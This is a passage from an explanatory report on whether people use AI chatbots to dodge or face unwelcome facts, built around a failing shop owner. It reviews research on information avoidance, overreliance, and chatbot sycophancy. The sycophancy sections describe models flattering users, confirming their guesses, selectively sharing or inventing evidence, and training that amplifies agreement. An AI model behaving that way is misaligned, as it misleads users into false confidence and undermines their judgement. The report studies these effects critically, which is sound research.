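# Reliance on AI chatbots for truth: do people use them to avoid unwelcome facts, and do they come to depend on them?

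## What it means to avoid a truth and to depend on a chatbot for it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People now ask them factual questions they once took to a friend, a doctor or an accountant. They may not want to hear the answer to some of these, such as whether a symptom is serious, who was at fault in a quarrel, or whether a welcome news story is false. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have all studied parts of this use of chatbots. They disagree about whether it helps people avoid unwelcome facts or face them, and about how it affects people's own judgement.

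Suppose the owner of a small shop suspects that the business is failing. Sales have fallen for eight months, and the owner has left the bank statements unopened in a drawer. One evening the owner asks a chatbot about the business.

The owner may photograph the statements without reading them, upload them to a chatbot, and ask whether the shop can pay its debts. If the chatbot says that the shop loses money every month, the owner has learned what they could not bear to work out, but their only evidence is the chatbot's answer.

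Or the owner may leave the drawer shut, mention a slow season and the roadworks outside, and ask the chatbot whether a few bad months are normal in retail. The chatbot can truthfully answer yes, but the owner got this reassurance by choosing what to put in the question.

Or the owner may have asked a chatbot about every price change and supplier contract for two years and lost the ability to read a set of accounts. It hardly matters whether the answers are welcome. Even if they have all been right so far, the owner would have no way of noticing a wrong one.

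One person could show all three habits in a week, but each needs different evidence. To study whether people hand unwelcome facts over to a chatbot, a researcher has to offer them bad news and see whether they take it. To study reassurance, the researcher has to look at what people believe and do after a chatbot agrees with them. A researcher can detect a lost skill only by taking the chatbot away.

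### Avoiding information and bending it

In standard economics, information is valuable to the extent that it leads to better decisions, so nobody should turn down a free fact unless ignorance brings some strategic advantage. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, reviewed a large body of evidence that people often do. They call it active avoidance when a person knows the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. The owner who leaves statements unread in a drawer meets both conditions. An owner who has never heard of a cash-flow forecast is not avoiding one, and an owner who cannot afford an accountant may simply be short of money.

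Some of the clearest evidence comes from a medical experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, described by Golman and colleagues, in which participants could learn whether they carried either of two herpes viruses. Five percent would give up $10 to avoid the result for type 1, and 16 percent would do so for type 2, which most participants thought was more serious. Investors show a similar "ostrich effect", logging in to their accounts less often when the market has fallen. Those with the largest holdings, who arguably most need the information, avoid it more.

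Most of the reasons for avoidance concern feelings. Bad news causes anxiety and disappointment, and it can cause regret by showing what another choice would have brought. A confirmed loss also takes up more of a person's attention than a suspected one. People also avoid facts to stay optimistic. Those at risk of Huntington's disease who skip the genetic test make life plans much like those of people who know they do not carry the mutation. And people avoid facts that conflict with their beliefs, especially beliefs they have spent money or years on. A shop owner with a second mortgage on the business has nearly all of these reasons not to learn that it is failing. Other reasons are strategic. A union leader may choose not to poll members about management's first offer, because not knowing how many would accept it helps in the bargaining. A shop owner who does not know that the business is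 failing can reassure a lender without lying.

The disappointment account can be expressed mathematically. Suppose, for example, that the owner's comfort is the square root of *p*, the chance they give the shop of surviving, so that each further bit of hope adds less comfort than the last. With *p* at one half, comfort before looking is √0.5, or about 0.71. Opening the drawer reveals whether the shop will survive, so comfort becomes either 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5. Looking therefore lowers expected comfort by about 0.21, and the owner should look only if acting on the knowledge is worth more than that. Golman and colleagues object that this account predicts far more avoidance than researchers observe. In one experiment, participants even paid for information that could not have changed their decision.

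People are much more willing to learn possible bad news when they can do something about it. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi, between 33 and 47 percent of people were willing to take a genetic test for a condition with no treatment, compared with between 80 and 93 percent when a treatment was available. This suggests that an owner who sees a way to cut the losses should be more willing to look at them.

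Avoiding a truth is not always a mistake. Investors who don't check their portfolios may avoid selling in a panic. But avoidance also prolongs uncertainty, which can do harm of its own. Smith and colleagues followed patients after bowel surgery and found that those with an irreversible operation returned to ordinary happiness within six months, while those who could still hope for a reversal grew steadily unhappier.

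Golman and colleagues use the word avoidance broadly, to include misreading a fact or conveniently forgetting it. For clarity, this report uses two separate terms. *Information avoidance* means choosing not to learn something available, even when it is free and might help, as when the owner leaves the drawer shut. *Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, as when the owner reads the statements and decides that the last eight months do not count.

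In the classic paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Bias affects how they search for that support. Someone who wants to expect success at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, finds a theory about why their personality suits academic work, and never notices that their memory could also have supported the opposite conclusion. People often have to accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong.

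This limit matters for chatbots because a chatbot can supply in seconds, in the tone of an impartial outsider, a justification that a person would otherwise have had to assemble alone. It can also supply the kind of strong contrary argument that Kunda thought was hard to resist. A person's aim affects their reasoning too. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to defend their judgement to others reasoned with less bias, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

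### Relying too much, too little or about right

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or handing the system a decision it should not make. *Underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. The basic scheme has four cells, filled in here for the shop.

| | The chatbot's answer is right | The chatbot's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner follows it** | Appropriate reliance: the owner accepts that the shop is losing money, and it is | Overreliance: the owner accepts that the shop is sound, and it is not |
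| **The owner does not follow it** | Underreliance: the owner dismisses a correct warning | Appropriate self-reliance: the owner spots the mistake and sets the answer aside |

Underreliance on AI can do as much damage as overreliance, though the public tends to worry more about overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a hypothetical doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, and patients may die as a result. In the team question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), players missed 3.9 percent of their chances to gain from an AI system's correct answer, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10 percent when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

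The four cells leave out what the person believed before getting the advice. If the owner already believed that the shop was failing and the chatbot agrees, following its answer doesn't show whether the owner can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used a stricter measure to deal with this. Researchers record each person's answer before the advice arrives, then measure only how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who began right keep their answer despite incorrect advice.

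*Calibrated reliance* means following a source when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. This standard depends on the odds beforehand, whereas the table depends on whether the answer turned out to be right. Suppose a chatbot answers 19 out of 20 bookkeeping questions correctly, and the owner can't tell which answer is wrong. Following all 20 answers is well calibrated, even though the table would count following the wrong one as overreliance. This difference matters for the debate over *epistemic dependence*, which means believing something on a source's word without having the evidence or being able to judge it oneself. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that such dependence can be rational.

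*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling; either can occur without the other. It also separates a single lapse from *overdependence*, a lasting pattern of substituting a machine's output for one's own judgement. The paper describes overreliance as typically unintentional, but *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may also come from a wish to escape responsibility for a decision. That possibility is more interesting in the case of the shop owner, who may want somebody else to have decided. Personal advice is also difficult to assess because it often has no verifiably correct answer. Records can show whether the shop lost money last year, but they can't settle whether the owner should close it.

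Explanations of overreliance often involve two mechanisms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Cognitive offloading* is using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Viktor Kewenig, a neuroscientist at Microsoft Research, argued in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* that chatbots widen what people can offload, from remembering dates to critical thinking.

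### How training can make a chatbot agreeable

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant, so telling the owner of a sound business that it is sound doesn't count. One source of the tendency is *preference training*. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting the raters' choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If raters even slightly favour answers that share the user's opinion, the scores will reflect that preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of such a preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tagged 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and estimated how strongly each feature predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive, although no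 single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Training can turn a small scoring advantage for agreeing answers into a large increase in agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised case in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of training. Suppose an untrained model tells our owner that the shop is fine half the time, and agreeing answers score 0.2 higher than correcting ones. After training, the model agrees 73 percent of the time at β = 5 and 88 percent at β = 10. The increase is smaller when the model starts out nearly certain of the truth. If it initially agreed only 1 percent of the time, training at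 β = 5 would raise that to about 3 percent. On this account, the danger is greatest when the model is unsure, as it is likely to be when it has only the owner's description of the shop.

How strongly raters prefer agreeable answers is less settled than the 2023 result suggested. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where agreement was warranted. It also depended heavily on who did the rating. When users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points among visitors to an open voting site, but slightly negative among annotators recruited by another project across five countries. Human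 ratings therefore only partly explain why models agree with users. They also found that automated judges can push a model towards agreement when their instructions stress values such as supportiveness, and that a user profile placed just before the question can do so after training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure of this kind, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

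### Four views and the questions that divide them

Some researchers conclude from this that agreeable chatbots help people avoid unwelcome facts, since the owner can now get reassurance that looks like analysis. Others think chatbots make such facts easier to face, because the owner can ask in private about something they would be ashamed to show an accountant. A third group worries that people who use chatbots think less, and would worry about the owner even if every answer were frank and correct. Still others hold that depending on a reliable source is ordinary and can be rational, as when the owner trusts an accountant.

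These views differ on four questions that evidence can address. The first is whether people choose to hear unwelcome things when they could hear something more pleasant. The hope that chatbots help people face facts largely depends on this. The second is whether agreeable or personalised advice changes what people believe and do, because flattery that nobody acts on would do little harm. The third, on which the worry about thinking less depends, is whether people reason worse once the chatbot is taken away. The fourth is how common harmful dependence is in everyday use, since an effect that researchers can produce in a laboratory may still be rare outside it.

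## The view that agreeable chatbots help people avoid unwelcome facts

### Reasons on request

People who hold this view start from Kunda's point that a person who wants to believe something still needs reasons that seem sound. The philosopher Williams (2022) calls this the rationalisation constraint in *The marketplace of rationalizations*.

A rationalisation, in Williams's sense, is information that somebody creates or selects to support a belief that a person wants to hold for reasons other than its truth. That somebody can be another person. When many people want to believe the same thing, others can earn money or status by supplying reasons to believe it, and Williams's main example is partisan news. These reasons can be true. Readers have no use for a story they know to be false, and an outlet can support their beliefs by choosing which true stories to run. Williams cites Puglisi and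 Snyder, who found that newspapers aimed at Democratic readers gave more space to scandals involving Republican politicians, while newspapers aimed at Republican readers did the reverse.

There is no such market for private wishes. Someone who wants to believe that they don't have a drug problem, or that their shop will survive, usually has to find the reasons alone, because no columnist will argue their particular case. Williams allows an exception for authoritarian rulers, who can reward the people around them for justifying whatever they want to believe. The article is about political media and appeared some months before ChatGPT, but its argument extends easily to chatbots, which can give a shop owner the kind of justifications that rulers get from the people around them.

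A review article, *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), makes the case about chatbots directly. Its main example is a woman who reads that a political party she dislikes has secretly diverted public funds. Instead of asking a chatbot whether reliable evidence supports the claim, she asks whether the party didn't divert public funds, which hints at the answer she expects. The chatbot may reply with real past controversies and leave out context that would weaken the claim. The reply is easy to read, which tends to make people judge a statement truer. She takes it as an impartial system's finding, although her question shaped it, and then asks about the party's other scandals. The article calls the result "artificial confidence", meaning certainty that comes from the way the exchange works rather than from new evidence. It predicts the same result when someone asks whether a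 business plan is viable or a symptom is probably harmless. Such a person can also feel less responsible for the conclusion, because a clever machine appears to have reached it.

Some steps of this argument have better support than others. Models do seem to agree more readily than people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. But the article treats raters' preference for agreement as settled, while the preference Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured was sometimes close to zero. One experiment the article relies on also makes it harder to blame the chatbot. Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side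 rated the study it agreed with as better and became more confident in its view. A motivated user might therefore become more convinced even after talking to a chatbot that presents the evidence fairly.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that users are less likely to check an answer when it is close to what they expected. Under that assumption, a company that wants its model to look reliable does best with answers that lean towards the user's expectation, even if nobody rewards agreement itself. If the shop owner expected reassurance, they would be less likely to check a mistaken reassurance than a mistaken warning.

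### How confirming examples mislead a rational user

The argument so far assumes a user who wants a particular answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that unfounded confidence can also arise in a user who wants only the truth and reasons perfectly. They model this user as a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

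The user has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and is weighing several hypotheses about what produced it. They pick one, *h*\*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tell the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and draws its next example from the world as it is, p(*d* | true process). If the truth is among the user's hypotheses, enough of these examples will lead the user to it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example from p(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution expected if the user's hypothesis were correct. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as fresh evidence about the world.

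Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot user is trying to find the rule behind sets of three numbers. The user's rule allows 10 triples, and the true rule allows those 10 and 90 more. If triples were drawn at random from whichever rule was true, each of the 10 would have a probability of 1/10 under the user's rule and 1/100 under the true one, so each triple that fit the user's rule would multiply the odds in its favour by 10. A user who assumes the triples are random and starts by giving their rule a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, goes to 71 percent after one such triple, 96 percent after two and 99.6 percent after three. But the triples gave no evidence for the rule, because the chatbot picked them to fit it and would have picked the same ones whichever rule was true. If the chatbot had drawn at random from all 100, nine times out of ten it would have shown a triple that the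 user's rule forbids, and one of those is enough to refute the rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis stays exactly where it started:

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

where *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. The reason is that users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the chatbot picks examples to match. The examples therefore turn up exactly as often as the users' own beliefs predict, and evidence that arrives just as predicted cannot shift the average.

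Using the numbers above, suppose 100 users each give the narrow rule a 20 percent chance. Twenty of them name it, see a triple that fits it, and raise their estimate to 71 percent. The other 80 name the broad rule. Eight of these see a triple that also fits the narrow rule, and they too raise their estimate to 71 percent. The remaining 72 see a triple that the narrow rule forbids and drop their estimate to zero. The average is still 20 percent, whereas with an unbiased chatbot it would have fallen to 7 percent after a single triple. Over more rounds, individual users become nearly certain of one rule or the other, but the share who end up believing the false one is no smaller than it was to begin with.

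### An experiment with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Most proposed triples that fitted their current guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers", and did not try to disprove it. The actual rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples fitted it too, and people kept their wrong guess.

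In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The researchers recruited 557 people online, and each used one of five versions of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone began with the triple 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they stated what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new triple.

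| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even triples, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Followed instructions to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Followed instructions to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Followed instructions to confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instructions on choosing triples (the default) | 5.9% |

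People who saw random triples were thus five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by 56.8 points, while confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points with the one that confirmed guesses. Seven in ten of the people who saw random triples still failed to find the rule, but most of those who failed had stopped trusting a wrong one.

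The gap between the confirming and contradicting chatbots, 8.4 against 14.1 percent, could be due to chance. The difference between random triples and the default chatbot is much clearer statistically, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. About 16 percent of the people who saw random triples left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with under 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This makes the comparison of confidence less reliable, but the gap of 62 points between random triples and the default is too wide for the dropouts to explain. If people left because the evidence kept going against them, the dropouts may be a small sign of avoidance, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

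The chatbot that praised people did no worse than the default one, and possibly better. This suggests that the harm came from the choice of examples and that flattering language contributed little. It is unclear why the default chatbot chose the examples it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that preference training may be responsible, but also that the model may have taken a stated guess as a request for help verifying it.

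The experiment's main limitation as evidence about avoidance is that participants had no reason to hope the rule was "goes up by two". The typical participant spent about five minutes on the task and was paid $1.10. The result shows that a popular chatbot can make people surer of a mistake, but not what happens when they want the mistake to be true, as the shop owner does. Wanting it to be true might make people cling to the confirming examples, or the higher stakes might make them more careful.

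### Delusional spiralling

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use a simulation, with no human participants, to study how far the same process could go in a long conversation. Press reports of chatbot users who came to believe outlandish things prompted the work.

The simulated user is undecided between two answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user voices one answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it, so someone who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 percent of the time. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π, it flatters the user by giving whatever report best supports the opinion they just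 voiced, making one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately. The user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial and updates their belief accordingly.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, up or down. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user becomes 99 percent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds, which takes 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They happened in half the conversations with one that always flattered, because the evidence was unrelated to the truth and the user's early opinions decided the outcome. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was clearly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

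Flattery drives the spiral because a user who leans towards the false answer voices it more often, gets more reports in its favour, and leans further. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood alone, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot also misled some users, but fewer than the flattering one did at every level of π.

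A chatbot that never states a falsehood can still set off the spiral, though less often, by choosing which true headlines to share. In the model, a headline picked at random has a 40 percent chance of favouring the false answer. When the chatbot has two true headlines to choose from, the chance that at least one favours the false answer is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. A user who keeps voicing the false opinion to a chatbot that always flatters but never lies will therefore hear true evidence for it in nearly two-thirds of rounds. By the same arithmetic, that user will tend to drift further into error once they are more than about 71 percent sure of the false answer. A user who voices the true opinion will hear support for it 84 percent of the time, so selection also speeds many users towards the truth.

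Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a full understanding of the chatbot's methods, except for how often it flattered, which the user had to work out along the way. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values the flattery was so obvious that the user stopped listening and ended up about as undecided as they had started. When the chatbot was also truthful, the rate of spirals still rose with π. It misled informed users more often than a flattering chatbot that made things up, probably because a slanted choice of true facts is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

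However, the remaining effect on informed users must be small. Probability theory implies that an undecided user who correctly understands how the chatbot works will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of flattery the user thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair reason for concern about public safety. But the large effects in the model, where up to half of users spiral, occur only with users who never suspect anything.

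### What users make of agreement

Both models therefore depend heavily on how users interpret what a chatbot tells them. In the example with the triples, the odds rose by a factor of 10 only because the user thought the triples were random. If the user had known the chatbot was picking triples to fit their guess, each one would have been equally likely under either rule, so the odds would not have changed and the user would have stayed at 20 percent.

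Some users suspect that chatbots agree with them too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 and closely read a selection. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a new company gave it deliberately weak business ideas and reported that it supported every one. Others posed as a different person, compared several chatbots, or noticed that the answer changed with the wording of the question. Many then wrote instructions to make the chatbot more critical. The study cannot show how common such suspicion is, because these users chose to discuss chatbots on a forum and the researchers searched for posts about flattery.

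Suspecting flattery doesn't always help, either. Chandra and colleagues cite two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and carried on spiralling. Some of the Reddit users, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirming answers. This fits the idea of avoidance better than either model does, but it is harder to reconcile with the rationalisation constraint, since an answer that they recognise as flattery should stop counting as a reason. Perhaps the chatbot comforts these users without persuading them much.

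Another difficulty is that a chatbot is sometimes right to defer to the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took exam questions that four leading models could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's stated source. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. Much apparent sycophancy may therefore be ordinary updating that gives too much weight to an unsupported claim.

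This makes the tendency hard to remove. In a further test, half of the suggested answers were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also changed its answer far less often when a credible source made the suggestion, 27 percent of the time against 98 percent. Instructions meant to curb deference to users lowered both rates. The study covers only factual questions with known answers, so it provides less evidence about praise or about who was at fault in a quarrel. Still, it shows why a chatbot that rarely agrees with users isn't necessarily a good adviser. If the shop owner writes that roadworks have closed the street since spring, a useful chatbot should take that into account, and the owner is usually its only source for such facts.

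The view is most plausible for questions that leave room for interpretation. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, observes that the need for a justification can stop people from forming wildly implausible beliefs. A ready supply of justifications should weaken that limit but not remove it. Williams notes that people overrate themselves less on traits that have objective criteria. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could much more easily persuade someone that a quarrel was the other person's fault than that an overdrawn account is in credit.

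Neither formal model includes avoidance. Their users want the truth and fail to get it, so a frank chatbot would solve their problem. It would not be enough for the shop owner who leaves the drawer shut, because even a frank chatbot would agree that a few bad months are normal in retail. To do better, it would have to ask for the bank statements, and the owner would have to be willing to open them.

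## The view that chatbots make unwelcome facts easier to face

Other researchers think a chatbot could make the owner more willing to open those statements. They think people often avoid a fact because finding it out means admitting something to another person. An accountant would see that the owner had left the drawer shut for eight months. A chatbot shows no disapproval, can answer many questions about accounts, and will explain the same balance sheet repeatedly at any hour. People may therefore ask it things they wouldn't ask anyone else.

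### Shame as a cost of asking

Most of the reasons Golman and colleagues list for avoiding information, such as anxiety and disappointment, come from the news itself, and a chatbot can do little about them. People can also feel ashamed in front of whoever delivers the news, and a chatbot might remove that shame.

In the earlier example, looking in the drawer lowered the owner's expected comfort by 0.21. Suppose that confessing to an accountant would lower it by another 0.10, and that acting on the answer is worth 0.25. The owner won't ask the accountant, because the total loss of 0.31 is more than 0.25, but will ask a chatbot if doing so causes no shame. If acting on the answer is worth only 0.15, the owner will ask neither. The argument therefore applies only to people who would look if no one were watching, not to those who dread the answer more than they value it.

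Some people describe chatbots as a way to get answers they want but are uncomfortable asking another person for. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta et al., 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about asking chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One respondent, who was considering identifying as non-binary and lived in a religious rural area, said they would be far more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person. Another had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation, because they had not yet come out to anyone.

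Privacy concerns also discouraged some respondents from using chatbots. One feared that a chatbot might pass information about transgender people to the government, so confiding in one may be riskiest for the people with the most to hide. Others complained that chatbots agree too readily. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, but the comparison group had only 13 people and the gap could be due to chance.

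### Experiments on embarrassment

*Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes seven experiments on embarrassing purchases, which marketing researchers Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek ran with more than 6,000 participants. In one, participants imagined choosing between an online pharmacy with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. More than 80 percent of those shopping for diarrhoea medicine preferred the chatbot, but those shopping for hay fever medicine had no such preference. That choice was hypothetical, but other experiments came closer to real behaviour. People gave more information to an obviously artificial matchmaker on a dating app when it asked about subjects such as body shape, and shoppers were more willing to share an email address with a chatbot to get free samples. When it was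 unclear whether the assistant was a person, people who embarrass easily tended to assume that it was.

Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes two experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang that found a similar pattern in professional advice. In the first, 965 people imagined having a large credit-card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human adviser when unavoidable medical bills had caused it, but not when frivolous spending had. The second, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers were said to be. People chose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough or if the AI was described as competent enough.

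Both of those experiments used imagined problems, but in a third, participants described a real and embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser. The researchers paid them more for disclosing more. Participants tried to justify their behaviour 33 percent of the time with a human and 15 percent of the time with an AI. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because someone who is making excuses may never describe the problem. But people may also make fewer excuses to a machine because they don't care about making a good impression on it, in which case they may not care much about its criticism either.

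A smaller laboratory study gives weaker support. *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info* (University of Kansas, 2025) describes an experiment in which 100 people watched film clips meant to embarrass them, anger them or leave them calm. Each participant then discussed COVID-19 vaccines with either a chatbot or a member of the laboratory staff. Embarrassed participants said they preferred chatbots for such information, while angry ones preferred humans. However, the embarrassment came from the clips, and participants had no secret to reveal.

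The main evidence against the view comes from *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults. Each was asked to imagine using a chatbot for two health conditions, one more sensitive than the other. People were slightly less inclined to use it for the sensitive condition (2.75 against 2.83 on a five-point scale, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation). They were also no more willing to disclose personal information about that condition.

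These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch participants did not choose between a chatbot and a person, and in their scenarios they had already seen a doctor or psychologist, so they had already had the awkward conversation. Someone may dislike discussing an eating disorder at all but still prefer a chatbot to a person if they have to discuss it. However, the Dutch result is evidence against the broader idea that people take their most sensitive questions to chatbots whenever they can.

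These studies all concern what people are willing to say, while older research looked at how they take bad news. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, in *Bad News?* (2022), found that customers reacted better to a disappointing offer when it came from a machine, and better to a pleasant surprise when it came from a person. One of their examples of a disappointing offer is a ride home that costs three times as much as the ride out. Customers thought the machine had no selfish motive for a high price and no kind motive for a low one. They gave a robot more credit for good offers when it looked more human.

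The study appeared before ChatGPT and concerned offers that customers received whether or not they wanted them. It suggests that a shop owner might resent a chatbot's verdict less than an accountant's, since the chatbot isn't trying to earn a fee. Garvey and colleagues also warned that a company could therefore use a machine to get customers to accept a poor deal.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

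The best evidence that people will accept correction from a chatbot comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that these beliefs met emotional needs, so evidence would do little to change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard a good enough reply. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

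The researchers asked Americans recruited online to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only those who gave at least 50. About 60 percent of participants then talked with a chatbot that was given their reasons and instructed to argue them out of the belief. The rest discussed a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversation had three rounds and took a little over eight minutes on average.

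In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). More than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. When the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not detectably risen again. Average belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by about three points.

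The effect was weaker among people who had more invested in the belief, falling to 5.8 points among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The conversations did not reduce belief among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments.

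Costello and colleagues took these results as a challenge to theories that explain conspiracy beliefs mainly by psychological needs. But the results fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning fairly well, since replying in detail to each of a believer's reasons leaves less support for the belief.

*Science* published a warning to readers about the paper in 2026, and Phelan summarises the warning in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20 percent. The figures in points above come from the original analysis. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk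 conspiracy theories*, political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Facts matter more than the messenger

The 2024 experiments did not establish why the conversations worked. Participants might have been responding to the evidence, or to a machine that seemed neutral, patient and polite. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

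| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants thought they were in a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot had instructions to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
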